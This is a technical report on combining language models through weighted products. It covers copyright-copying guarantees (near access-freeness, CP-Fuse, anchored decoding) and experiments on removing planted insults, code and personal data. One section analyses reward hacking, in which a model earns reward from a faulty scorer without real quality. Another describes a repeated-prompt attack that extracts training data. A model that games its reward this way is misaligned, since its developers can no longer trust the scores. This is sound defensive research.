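For the text "Hello wor", a sequence ending in " world" counts towards the byte "l", and one ending in " worth" counts towards the byte "t". The list of sequences stays short because only the tokens near the end of the text are still undecided. For random 100-character passages, which averaged 23.5 tokens, the method needed 0.72 extra tokens of computation.

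The conversion is exact except for the probability the model wrongly puts on token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. On English text, OLMo 2's loss was 0.85 bits per character before the conversion and 0.87 after it. Simply tokenizing the unfinished text and predicting the next character from those tokens gave a loss of 6.94.

Once both models predict bytes, a developer can multiply their probabilities as before. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) points out that byte-level generation is slower, because an average token is about four bytes long and each byte needs its own prediction. Chan and colleagues' sequential Monte Carlo took 76 to 155 seconds per JSON object at the byte level with 10 particles, and under 5 seconds at the token level.

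The same 2024 paper predicts that the choice of units will not affect accuracy, because it leaves each model's distribution over texts unchanged. That reasoning also applies to the text-level product, but not to a product rescaled at every step. If "a scientist", "a novelist" and "Carl Sagan" were single tokens, the token-level product would give "Carl Sagan" 70.4%, but with two tokens each, it gives 40%. With shorter units, the product is rescaled more often, and each prediction accounts for less of the text that follows.

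Chijiwa and colleagues use the tokens that both vocabularies share, which are longer units than bytes. Qwen2.5 and Falcon3, with roughly 152,000 and 131,000 tokens, share 63,552. The paper illustrates the effect of a missing token with a toy model that generates strings of zeros and ones. It starts with the token "00" 50% of the time and with "001" 30% of the time. If "001" is not in the shared vocabulary, its probability is added to that of "00", which rises to 80%. The token "1" then follows "00" with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%, although the original model never generates "00" followed by "1". The probability of every complete string stays the same. In their experiments, combining models this way was faster than combining them byte by byte.

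### Choosing where to combine

Other methods keep each model's own tokens, match the two vocabularies approximately and combine at every step. Yun and colleagues show how this can ruin a long answer. If the combination picks "So", the model with a single token for "Sofia" must continue from a split it never saw in training. In their example, the result was a stray character, "Ã", which became part of the text for the next prediction, and the output degenerated into repetitions of it. A page of reasoning has hundreds of places where such an error can occur, compared with one or two in a very short answer. On one set of mathematics problems, a method that combined at every token scored about 15 points below the better of its two members.

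Their remedy, SAFE, combines the models only at selected positions. One model, the drafter, writes the text, and the others, the verifiers, check it:

1. The drafter writes five tokens.
2. Each verifier splits the drafted text into its own tokens and computes its predictions for all of them in one pass.
3. The system looks for the first drafted token that passes two checks. The text before it must end at a token boundary for every verifier, and the models must not already agree on the token.
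4. If it finds one, it averages the models' predictions there, replaces the drafted token with the most probable one, and lets the drafter continue from that point. If not, it keeps all five tokens.

Suppose the drafter writes "Incorrect" as "Inc", "orr" and "ect", while a verifier has one token for the word. The system can combine their predictions at "Inc" or at the token after "ect", but not at "orr" or "ect", where the verifier would have to continue from part of a word.

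The models count as agreeing if the drafted token is every verifier's first choice, or if its average probability across all models is above one half. In either case, the token would also be the first choice after averaging, so skipping the combination doesn't change the output if the developer always takes the most probable token. SAFE combined the models at fewer than 20% of positions and was usually more accurate than combining them at every position.

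Differences in how the models split words probably don't cause all of the damage. Yun and colleagues also paired two models that split more than 99% of common words identically. Combining them at every token still lowered the score on one set of school mathematics problems by about six points, although it raised the score on a harder set.

SAFE averages probabilities by default. When the average is too flat to clearly favour any token, it can switch to the geometric mean, which is the weighted product with equal weights. The rule for skipping agreed tokens still holds for an equal-weight product of two models. If a token has probability a under one model and b under the other, any other token has probabilities of at most 1−a and 1−b. When a + b > 1, the product (1−a)(1−b) is smaller than ab, so the agreed token still ranks first. The rule can fail with unequal weights, so a developer who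 gives the second model a small weight would need a different test.

SAFE also uses the best-performing model as the drafter, which in this report's setting would be the main model. Wherever the system skips the combination, it keeps the drafter's tokens. The second model therefore has no influence inside a word that the two models split differently, and it cannot prevent the drafter from finishing an unwanted word that it has already begun.

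## Experiments on verbatim copying of training text

Verbatim copying is the clearest test of whether a weighted product can remove one behaviour and keep the rest. A developer can choose a second model whose training data excluded a particular novel, prompt the main model with a page of that novel, and count how many words of the continuation match the book. Insults and bad advice are harder to test because someone has to judge the output, and the second model may have learned the same habit.

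### Near access-freeness

In US law, a plaintiff who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A poet who happens to write a near-identical poem without seeing the original has infringed nothing. Vyas and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on a model's output probabilities. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model whose training gave it no access to C. A model s is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

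D(s(·|x) || safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k

where D is KL divergence or max-divergence. A model that meets the condition may still reproduce a work by accident, about as often as a model that never saw it. It may also repeat a text that the user pasted into the prompt, since the safe model would do the same.

The definition doesn't specify how to obtain the safe models. Training a separate model without each work would take as many runs as there are works. Vyas and colleagues need only two runs because they split the data into two halves and train a model on each. If each work appears in only one training document, the safe model for that work is the one trained on the half that doesn't contain it.

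The combined model must then stay close to both. The algorithm for this, CP-Δ, takes the equal-weight product of the two models if D is KL divergence, and the rescaled minimum if D is max-divergence. Let p and q be the two half-data models, neither of which is the "main" one here. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x) · q(x))

so 1 − H² is the normaliser Z at w = 0.5. Vyas and colleagues prove that the product is near access-free with

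k ≤ −2 · log(1 − H²)

This is the bound −log Z / w from the single-prediction case. The factor of 2 comes from bounding the larger of two divergences by their sum, which can make the bound loose. For example, when each model recites a different text half the time, the bound is 2 bits but the true divergence is 1 bit.

In 2023, Vyas and colleagues tried CP-Δ on pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of C4, a collection of web pages. They combined each pair in two ways, by taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities and by taking their product. With 350 million parameters, each model alone had a loss of 3.20 per token, compared with 3.16 for the minimum and 3.13 for the product. With 125 million parameters, the losses were 3.87, 3.78 and 3.70, in the same order. The product's average divergence from the farther of its two members was 1.7% of the next-token entropy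 for the larger pair and 4.5% for the smaller. The product therefore predicted slightly better than either member and stayed close to both, but the study did not measure copying in these models.

They extrapolated from the averages instead. If the divergence at every token stays near its average, the probability of a copied passage falls exponentially with its length. They concede that this assumption won't strictly hold. It is least plausible inside a memorised passage. In the earlier example, where one model gives each token of the passage 99% probability and the other gives it 5%, the product's divergence from the second model is about 1.5 nats per token, more than 20 times the average for the larger pair.

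### Discarding whole outputs

The second algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, CP-k, filters the outputs of a single model trained on all the data instead of multiplying models together. It draws a complete output and computes the log-ratio of the output's probability under that model to its probability under each safe model. If any log-ratio exceeds a threshold k, it discards the output and draws again. If a fraction ν of the draws passes, the resulting model has a max-divergence of at most k + log(1/ν) from each safe model.

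Vyas and colleagues measured copying with CP-k on images. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until the copies made up about 2% of the data, and trained image generators on it. The log-ratios of the outputs fell into two clusters, one for copies of the two pictures and one for everything else. A threshold of 500 bits, set between the clusters, removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

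A limit of 501 bits still makes an exact copy of an image extremely unlikely. It allows an image to be 2^501 times as likely as under the safe model, but the safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of only about 2^−7680. How strict a limit is depends on how improbable the protected work is under the safe model, which for text depends on the length of the passage.

The planted pictures were an easy case because the developers knew about both and put them in different halves of the data. A famous novel, however, may appear in thousands of documents. If a work appears in at most m documents, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m+1 parts, so that at least one part lacks the work. They train a model on each part and multiply the m+1 models with equal weights. Each model is then trained on a smaller share of the data, and the bound grows to −(m+1) · log Z.

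### CP-Fuse

CP-Fuse, which Abad and colleagues introduced in 2025, also combines two models trained on separate data, but it adjusts the weight at every token. He and colleagues, who later used it as a comparison, give the rule. Let A be the log-ratio of the combination's probability for the text so far to that of p, and let B be the same for q. The next-token distribution is the s that minimises the larger of

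KL(s||p) + A and KL(s||q) + B

The solution is a weighted product, or one of the two models alone, by the argument given earlier for the peak of −log Z. At the first token, A and B are zero, and the weight is the one at that peak. After that, the weight depends on B − A, which is log(p/q) for the text so far. The more probable that text is under p relative to q, the more weight q gets.

This works well against a memorised passage. In the example where p gives each token of the passage 99% and q gives it 5%, a product with a fixed weight of 0.5 gives each token about 70%. CP-Fuse gives the first token 60%, the second 21% and each later one 5%, because by then the text is so much more likely under p that all the weight is on q.

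The same accounting works badly if one model is better than the other. Ordinary text written with the main model's help soon becomes likelier under the main model, and the rule then shifts most of the weight to the weaker model. Two models of equal quality would avoid this problem because their advantages tend to cancel out over a text. CP-Fuse was designed for such pairs, but its scores below come from pairing a large main model with a much smaller safe one, which He and colleagues acknowledge departs from its assumptions.

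### Anchored decoding

He and colleagues pair a capable main model p with a safe second model q. Their method, anchored decoding, applies the KL-budget rule described earlier at each token and carries any unused budget forward.

The method also reduces the allowance when the prompt looks like memorised text. For each token of the prompt, it computes the log of p's probability for that token divided by q's, and replaces negative values with zero. The average of the five largest values is the prefix debt, which the method deducts once from the running allowance. The limit stays at zero until the accumulated allowance exceeds the debt. If the allowance k is 1 nat per token, the safe model alone writes the first six tokens after a prompt with a debt of 6 nats, but only the first token after a bland prompt with a debt of 1.5 nats.

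Two measurements support this design. He et al. used 180 excerpts from copyrighted novels, 180 requests for biographies and 180 story ideas posted on Reddit after the main model's training data ended. The Reddit prompts control for style, since they also call for fiction but the model can't have memorised them. When the main model continued the prompts, large values of KL(p||q) were most common after the novel excerpts. When the model copied text, it usually started early in the continuation, so strict control for a short period at the start covers much of the risk.

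### The six model pairs

The main models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, all without instruction training. The two safe models were Comma 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text, and TinyComma 1.8B, which He and colleagues trained on 169.5 billion tokens so that it would share Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The other five pairings of a main model with a safe model have different vocabularies, so for these the method works on bytes.

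To measure copying, they prompted the models with excerpts from 16 novels still under US copyright and compared the continuations with the originals. They used six measures of overlap, including shared words, the longest run of identical words and the total length of copied runs of at least six words. For each measure, the copying reduction is

(m_p − m) / (m_p − m_q)

where m is the score of the method under test, and m_p and m_q are the scores of the main and safe models. A reduction of 100% thus means copying no more than the safe model, which matches some phrases by chance. The final figure averages the six measures.

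The experiments measured ability by fluency and factuality. A language model rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5 and was told to ignore any suspicion that the text came from a known book. For factuality, the models wrote biographies, and an automatic checker computed the fraction of claims that web search results supported. The table gives factuality and then fluency for each method's best settings among those that reduced copying by at least 75%.

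| Safe model | Main model | Safe model alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.20 / 3.21 | 0.44 / 3.77 | 0.53 / 4.02 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.23 / 3.75 | 0.49 / 3.90 | 0.52 / 4.23 |
| TinyComma 1.8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.18 / 3.26 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.48 / 4.27 |
| Comma 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.25 / 3.95 | 0.42 / 3.98 | 0.49 / 4.30 |
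| TinyComma 1.8B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.27 / 3.97 | 0.47 / 3.75 | 0.56 / 4.43 |
| Comma 7B | Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.37 / 4.30 | below 75% | 0.56 / 4.46 |

TokenSwap, which Prashant and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the main model's probabilities for 110 common English words, such as "the" and "because", with those of a small model. Memorised sentences rarely run for long without one of these words, so the swap tends to interrupt the copying. All other words keep their original probabilities, which probably explains why TokenSwap preserves more factual knowledge than CP-Fuse. TokenSwap can't interrupt a passage that contains none of the listed words, and it needs a new list for each language.

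Anchored decoding scored highest in every row. Its factuality scores are the more impressive result. With TinyComma, about half of the combination's claims were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone, so knowledge that only the main model has can survive a large reduction in copying. Fluency is weaker evidence in the rows with Comma 7B, because that model scores 4.1 on its own. In both of the Comma 7B rows where TokenSwap reached the 75% level, its text was less fluent than that of Comma 7B alone.

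He and colleagues expect less loss of ability with a stronger safe model, because it forces smaller changes on the main model. The results in the table support this only modestly. Replacing TinyComma with Comma 7B raised fluency by 0.03 to 0.21 but changed factuality by at most 0.01 in either direction. The Llama 3.1 comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the safe model's strength, because one pair worked on tokens and the other on bytes.

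Methods that use only the main model did worse. A system prompt telling the model not to reproduce copyrighted material barely reduced copying, and with Qwen copying rose slightly. MemFree, which blocks any token that would complete a listed word sequence, reached 75% with only one pair, at 0.37 and 3.18. R-CAD runs the main model with and without a retrieved copyrighted passage in its context and lowers the probability of tokens that the passage makes more likely. It reached 75% with four pairs, with factuality between 0.36 and 0.46, but running time doubled because the method runs the large model twice.

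With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, anchored decoding took about 1.1 times as long as the main model alone. The small model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic, and the rest of the delay probably comes from moving and combining the two sets of predictions. The 1.1 figure doesn't apply to the byte-level version, which is slower.

A 75% average reduction doesn't show how the remaining copying is distributed. It could be short matches in many continuations or long recitations in a few, and a rights holder would care much more about the long recitations.

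### Which parts of the method matter

In experiments with TinyComma and Llama 3.1, He and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. The comparison most relevant to weighted products replaced the product with a switch that, at each token, used the main model if its divergence was within the allowance and the safe model otherwise. At the same level of copying, the switch preserved less ability than the product did, so blending the models has a benefit beyond detecting risky tokens.

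Another variant, in which the safe model wrote a fixed number of opening tokens and the main model wrote the rest, also did worse. Removing the prefix debt gave worse results too, as did averaging over all the prompt's tokens instead of the five with the largest ratios. Window sizes of one, three, five and seven tokens gave similar results.

Carrying unused budget forward worked better than a fixed limit per token. It also worked better than making the whole budget available at the start, which lets the main model write freely until the budget runs out and then leaves the rest to the safe model. Copying begins early, so that variant uses the most budget where the risk of copying is highest.

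Replacing KL divergence with max-divergence turns the product into the clipping rule described earlier. This change improved fluency for a given reduction in copying but lowered factuality.

### The guarantee against the measurements

For outputs of up to 200 tokens, an allowance of k nats per token guarantees that anchored decoding's total KL divergence from the safe model is at most 200 times k. He and colleagues tried values of k from 0.1 to 20, which give limits of 20 to 4,000 nats. The byte-level version allows up to 800 bytes, so the same values give limits of 80 to 16,000 nats. The team chose the settings in the table based on how much copying they measured, and the budgets for those settings may differ from pair to pair.

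The 50-token passage shows how strong a guarantee such budgets give. The safe model would recite it with a probability of about e^−150. The third column below gives the limit for rare events derived earlier, and the last column gives the probability that anchored decoding, without any prefix debt, begins its output with the whole passage.

| Allowance k | Total budget K | Guaranteed limit | Actual probability |
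|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 14% | about 1 in 10^38 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67% | about 1 in 10^21 |
| 1 | 200 | none | about 1 in 6 trillion |
| 2 | 400 | none | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 3 | 600 | none | 61%, as in the main model alone |

For this passage, the guarantee is weak at the two smallest allowances in the sweep and empty at all the others. In practice, the method suppresses the passage almost completely at allowances up to 1 and strongly at 2. At 3, the main model's divergence of 2.9 nats per token is within the allowance, so the method no longer suppresses the passage. Unless the settings in the results table used very small budgets, the claim of protection for passages like this is supported by measured behaviour, not by the proof.

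The gap between the two columns arises partly because the guarantee must also cover a passage that comes late in the output, and not only because the proof is loose. Suppose k is 1 and the models agree exactly on the first 150 tokens. The method then has 150 nats of unused budget, and reciting the passage in full takes about 146. The main model therefore completes the passage 61% of the time, whereas with the same k the probability at the start of the output is one in 6 trillion. Real models never agree exactly, but the tests provide little evidence about this risk. Their prompts came straight from the novels, so copying was likely to begin at once, and the overlap measures covered only the first 100 words.

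Max-divergence gives a far stronger guarantee for the same budget. With a total budget of 100 nats, it limits the probability of generating the passage to about one in 4 × 10^21, regardless of where any unspent budget is used. Above 150 nats, it also guarantees nothing. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee would therefore choose the clipping rule with an allowance below about 0.75 per token and accept some loss of factuality.

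He and colleagues warn against reading their guarantee as legal clearance. The guarantee is relative to the safe model, whose openly licensed training data may still contain famous lines quoted in a blog or forum.

### Copying within the definition

Even a satisfied guarantee can leave room for copying. Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this with two constructions.

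The first concerns CP-Δ. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas, so a user may legitimately ask for a rhyming book about setting out in life, as long as it doesn't quote an existing one. Cohen imagines a training algorithm that stores every document under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the document, and otherwise it behaves normally. After the training data is split, only the half used to train p contains the work. Given the description, p returns the work with certainty, while q gives it some tiny probability. Every other output has zero probability under p, so the minimum of p and q is also zero for those outputs, and rescaling raises the probability of the work to 100%. The weighted product gives the same result.

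This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues, because their bound on k varies with the prompt. If q gives the work a probability of one in a billion, the bound is about 30 bits, which is enough to permit copying. A fixed bound well below the work's improbability in bits under the safe model would rule out the construction.

The proof also depends on exact zeros, which softmax doesn't produce. If p gave the work 99.9% and divided the rest as q does, the equal-weight product would give the work only about 0.1%. The result shows that the definition permits copying, but it is weak evidence that products of real language models copy when given a description.

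The second construction works for any fixed k, however small, and exploits repeated prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and another model answers prompt number i with a coin that shows the i-th bit of the training data 51% of the time. The second model's max-divergence from the safe model is only 0.02 nats. The guarantee covers only a single response, and leakage adds up over many, so a user who repeats each prompt tens of thousands of times and takes the majority answer can recover the data almost without error.

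This limitation also applies to anchored decoding, because its budget resets with each request. Cohen cites an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that used repeated prompts against CP-k for image generation and reliably obtained infringing images. He considers this good but not conclusive evidence, because the version of CP-k they attacked differed from the original. He also grants that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

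### A clean room for the user

Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model, including repeated prompts and later editing. It is based on clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. For each protected work, Cohen imagines the same user working with a model trained on data without that work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if the chance of copying in this setting is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

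One way to meet this definition is differential privacy, a property of randomised training. It requires that adding or removing one training item change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. Cohen proves that such training is clean with

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

where N is the number of protected works that the data draws on. The theorem needs a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work.

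The factor N makes the result hard to use. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and no slack, κ is about 30 million times β, so someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million for this case, which the formula doesn't support. He conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even a user who accepts a 10% risk is close to the limit. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a foundation model, but sees more promise in fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Also, nobody can check whether a given user is blameless.

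Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object to the whole approach in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?*. As Cohen presents their argument, limits on a model's dependence on its data can be too strict, because the law lets anyone reuse facts, ideas and public-domain works, and allows some copying of protected text as fair use. The limits are too lenient when the same protected wording appears in many training documents, since removing one of them changes little. Cohen agrees with both points but denies that anyone meant to replace copyright law with a formula. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, so he considers excessive strictness a drawback but cannot accept leniency.

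A product of two models also fails to prevent copying of wording that is repeated in the training data, because both models can memorise it and multiplying them does not remove what both have memorised. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann note, and Cohen also reports, that it is no legal defence that a defendant would have copied the work from somewhere else. So a model can stay close to a "safe" one and still infringe if the safe model learned the same wording from a quotation.

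## Experiments on toxic, unsafe and reward-hacking output

Insults and unsafe answers usually have no original text to check against, so researchers either plant a fault they can recognise later or use an automatic classifier to judge the output. Some experiments multiply by a safer model (a positive weight), as in the copying experiments. Others divide by a model that has the fault (a negative weight), and most of the guarantees then fail.

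### Planted faults

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, planted three kinds of fault by fine-tuning public models on invented material. The first was 300 pieces of code with odd function names and rarely used libraries, which stood in for copyrighted code. The second was 300 questions and phrases, each followed by an insulting reply, and the third was 400 personal details such as email addresses and passwords. A penalty on changes to the parameters helped preserve the models' other abilities. The second model, q, was a smaller public model from the same family and had not been trained on the planted material. They combined the models using the token-level product.

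Small public models train on much the same web pages as large ones, so they may share the large models' natural faults. When experimenters deliberately add a new fault to the main model, only that model has it, which is the most favourable case for a product of models.

The table shows the results for insults, with Llama 2 13B as the main model and Llama 2 7B as the second, sampled at a temperature of 0.2. The second column gives the average number of eight-token runs per completion that match the planted reply. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

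| Weight w on the second model | Eight-token matches | LAMBADA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.10 | 76.3% | 40.3% |
| 0.2 | 4.73 | 77.0% | 38.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.43 | 77.1% | 36.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 76.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 76.2% | 30.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 74.9% | 27.0% |

A weight of 0.2 hardly reduces the insults, but a weight of 0.6 removes 87% of the matches. The formula predicts such a sudden drop. Suppose the main model gives a planted token a probability of 99%, the second model gives it 0.1%, and only one other token is possible. If w is the second model's weight, the log-odds of the planted token are 4.6 · (1−w) − 6.9 · w, which reaches zero at w = 0.4. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by five, so the token's probability falls from 99.7% at w = 0.3 to 0.3% at w = 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it would fall only from 76% to 24% over the same range.

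Suppressing the planted token takes a smaller weight when the main model prefers that token less strongly. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained a milder version of the faulty model, with a third as many fine-tuning steps. A weight of 0.4 reduced the overlap with the planted replies by 66% in the mild version and by 31% in the strong one.

How much ability the product loses depends on the test. On LAMBADA, it did slightly better than either model alone at most weights. On LogiQA, it lost 38% of the main model's advantage over the second model at a weight of 0.6, and 72% at 0.8, the weight that nearly eliminated the insults.

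The code results differed between the two pairs of models. With CodeLlama 13B and 7B, a weight of 0.4 removed 87% of the eight-token matches with the planted code, and a weight of 0.6 removed all of them. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 34.5% to 32.2% and 31.7%, respectively. The second model alone solved 30.0%. With StarCoder 15.5B and 3B, a weight of 0.6 removed 57% of the main model's excess overlap with the planted code, but also 51% of its advantage on the programming problems.

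Li, Liu and colleagues draw the same favourable conclusion from both pairs, but the trade-off for StarCoder was almost proportional. The planting had also barely worked on StarCoder, which had about 1% as many four-token matches as CodeLlama. Much of the remaining overlap may therefore be ordinary resemblance between programs.

Reducing leaks of personal details required the largest weight. The main model was Pythia 2.8B, and the second model had 160 million parameters. At w = 0.8 and a temperature of 0.2, the number of leaked details fell by 85%, but the LAMBADA score dropped from 62.4% to 44.4%, close to the second model's 37.9%. At a temperature of 0.8, the same weight only halved the number of leaks.

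Part of the difficulty may be that a second model assigns similar probabilities to every possible digit of a phone number it hasn't seen. Suppose it gives each of the ten digits 10%, while the main model gives the memorised digit 99% and splits the rest evenly. At w = 0.6 the memorised digit still has a 63% probability, and it remains the most likely digit at every weight below one. With insults, the second model gives an ordinary reply a much higher probability than an insult, which can shift the product towards the ordinary reply.

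In a further test, the main model wrote the first two tokens of each output and the second model wrote the rest. This removed more than 99% of the insults and left the LAMBADA and LogiQA scores identical to the main model's. But LAMBADA asks for a single word, so the main model probably wrote most of the scored answers. The result is weak evidence about tasks with long answers, where the weaker second model would write nearly all of the text.

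### Intervening only when the main model is unsure

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, bring in the second model only when the main model's most likely token has a probability below 40%. Their main models have 8 to 9 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the second models are instruction-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The method, BlendIn, takes the most likely token from

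(1−c) · p(x) + c · q(x)

This is a linear mixture with a changing weight, not a product. The weight c is the second model's highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. It gets a bonus of at most 0.1 if the second model's first choice is also plausible under the main model. Gan and colleagues call this "quality-aware", but it measures confidence, so the second model gets a large weight even when it is confidently wrong.

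BlendIn's trigger makes it unsuitable for removing behavior that the main model produces with high confidence. If the main model gives each token of an insult a probability of 99%, BlendIn never uses the second model.

Gan and colleagues compare BlendIn with NUDGING, an earlier method in which the second model alone chooses the token whenever the main model is unsure. On samples of 100 questions, they report improvements of up to 50%, the largest being a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers on XSTest, a set of safety prompts, with a Llama model guiding a Gemma model. On the full test, both methods scored 90% with this pair. The difference between NUDGING's 10% on the sample and 90% on the full test is far too large to be sampling error, so something else about the two tests must have differed. Across the nine full tests, which also covered mathematics and truthfulness, the gains ranged from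 zero to two percentage points, within the confidence intervals.

With NUDGING, pairs in which the second model chose more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse. Capping the share at 15% lowered accuracy further, because the cap blocked good suggestions along with bad ones. The correlation doesn't show that the second model's interventions caused the failures, since the same questions may be hard for both models.

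### Rewards as members of the product

A response that earns a high reward without the quality the developers actually want is an example of reward hacking. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, treat the reward as another member of a weighted product. For a model p and a reward R(y) for a whole response y, they sample from

s(y) ∝ p(y)^a · exp(b · R(y))

The exponent a acts as an inverse temperature on the model, and b sets the strength of the reward. Once normalised, exp(R(y)) is a distribution over responses, so the formula is a product of two distributions, the model and the normalised reward, with exponents a and b. The resulting distribution s maximises the average of b · R(y) + (a−1) · log p(y) under s, minus KL(s||p). When a = 1, this is the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

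SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. It can combine any number of models and rewards, and the weights may be negative and need not sum to one. To sample from the pool approximately, the method draws n complete responses from one model, scores each response with every member, and picks one with a probability that corrects for how it was drawn. The method rescales over whole responses, as in the text-level product, and the approximation improves as n grows.

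A small example shows how the weights affect reward hacking. Suppose the model gives four answers probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The first answer is correct, but a faulty reward gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. With a = 1 and b = 3, the probability of the rewarded wrong answer rises from 20% to 83%, and that of the correct answer falls to 12%. With b = −3, the probability of the correct answer rises to 74%.

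Wang and colleagues choose the weights using a small set of problems with known answers. They set every weight to one at first, then adjust the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true score. The system then uses these weights on new problems, where it has no access to the true score.

Their test of reward hacking used multiple-choice science questions with pictures and an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on another 4,041. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, got 63.4% right when its answers were sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Answers chosen by the reward alone were only as accurate as the reward, which could be far worse.

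The calibrated pool generally did at least as well as either member. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing on these questions, b became negative, because an unreliable reward still helped identify wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues required b to be at least zero, it fell to zero in this range, and the pool used only the model.

This result shows that calibration can detect a bad reward, but the artificial reward made errors at a fixed rate. Real reward hacking often exploits a systematic weakness, such as a judge's bias towards long answers, and gets worse when a model is trained to exploit that weakness. The method also needs 200 cases whose true quality someone can check, which is easy for science questions but hard for behaviour that nobody knows how to score.

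In a second experiment, four small language models scored up to 200 solutions to each school mathematics problem. When one of the three weaker models generated the solutions, the calibrated pool tended to beat choosing a solution by any single model's score or by the unweighted sum of the scores. When either of the two weakest models generated them, the pool gave by far the largest weight to the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, but stayed below the 81.5% that Phi-3.5-mini reached on its own. Some weights on the weaker models were negative.

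A negative weight b on a reward between 0 and 1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^|b|, whereas dividing by a language model's probabilities can change them by an arbitrarily large factor.

### What a negative weight does to the guarantees

Write w = −v, with v positive. The combination is then

r(x) = p(x)^(1+v) / (q(x)^v · Z)

and it lowers tokens that q likes more than p does. The second model is now one that has the fault, preferably in a stronger form than the main model. The exponents still sum to one, so the identities for KL divergence and log loss still hold, but the normaliser behaves differently. It is the sum of p(x) · (p(x)/q(x))^v over all tokens, which gives

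log Z = v · D_(1+v)(p||q)

Because Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, log Z is at least v · KL(p||q), and Z is at least one. The loss is

L(r) = (1+v) · L(p) − v · L(q) + log Z

With positive weights, the combination's loss could be no higher than the weighted average of its members' losses. Here the corresponding weighted sum, (1+v) · L(p) − v · L(q), is the lowest the loss can be. The two members' losses set no upper limit, because log Z can be arbitrarily large.

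Division can still improve prediction. Subtracting L(p) gives

L(r) − L(p) = log Z − v · (L(q) − L(p))

Because log Z is at least v · KL(p||q), a negative weight can lower the loss only if q's loss exceeds p's by more than KL(p||q). A positive weight can lower it only if the gap is smaller than KL(p||q). So for a given pair of models and true distribution, at most one sign of the weight can lower the loss.

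The upper limit on the probability of a behaviour also becomes a lower limit. For a set of outputs E, the factor Z_E is now at least one, so r(E) is at least p(E)^(1+v) / (q(E)^v · Z). There is also no longer a guarantee that r is at least as close to p as q is.

In a simple example, the main model assigns probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to three tokens, the third of which is unwanted, and a faulty model assigns (0.30, 0.20, 0.50). At v = 1 the combination is about (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), so the unwanted token's probability falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the correct probabilities are 60% for the first token and 0.1% for the third, combining the models lowers the loss from 0.79 to 0.73. If the main model was exactly right, the loss rises from 0.90 to 1.03.

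### The plausibility cutoff

A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that make no sense in a given place. Both models give them tiny probabilities, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous. The next table adds one such token to the example and subtracts its probability from that of the unwanted token.

| Token | Main model p | Faulty model q | Combination at v = 1 | With a cutoff |
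|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 10.3% | 71.9% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 3.9% | 26.9% |
| Unwanted | 9.99% | 50% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Nonsensical | 0.01% | one in a billion | 85.7% | 0 |

The main model would write the nonsensical token once in 10,000 times, but the combination writes it six times out of seven because the faulty model gives it an even lower probability.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores each token by log p(x) − log q(x), where p is a large model and q a small one from the same family. This score can favor a token that both models give a very low probability. In a passage about Hawaii, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. It got the highest score because the first probability is about 37,500 times the second.

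In the formula with exponents 1+v and −v, the main model's probability also affects the result, which gives some protection. At v = 1, the unscaled value of "NetMessage" is only about 0.0001. But at v = 2 it is 4.2, higher than the value of 1 for a token to which both models assign probability 1.

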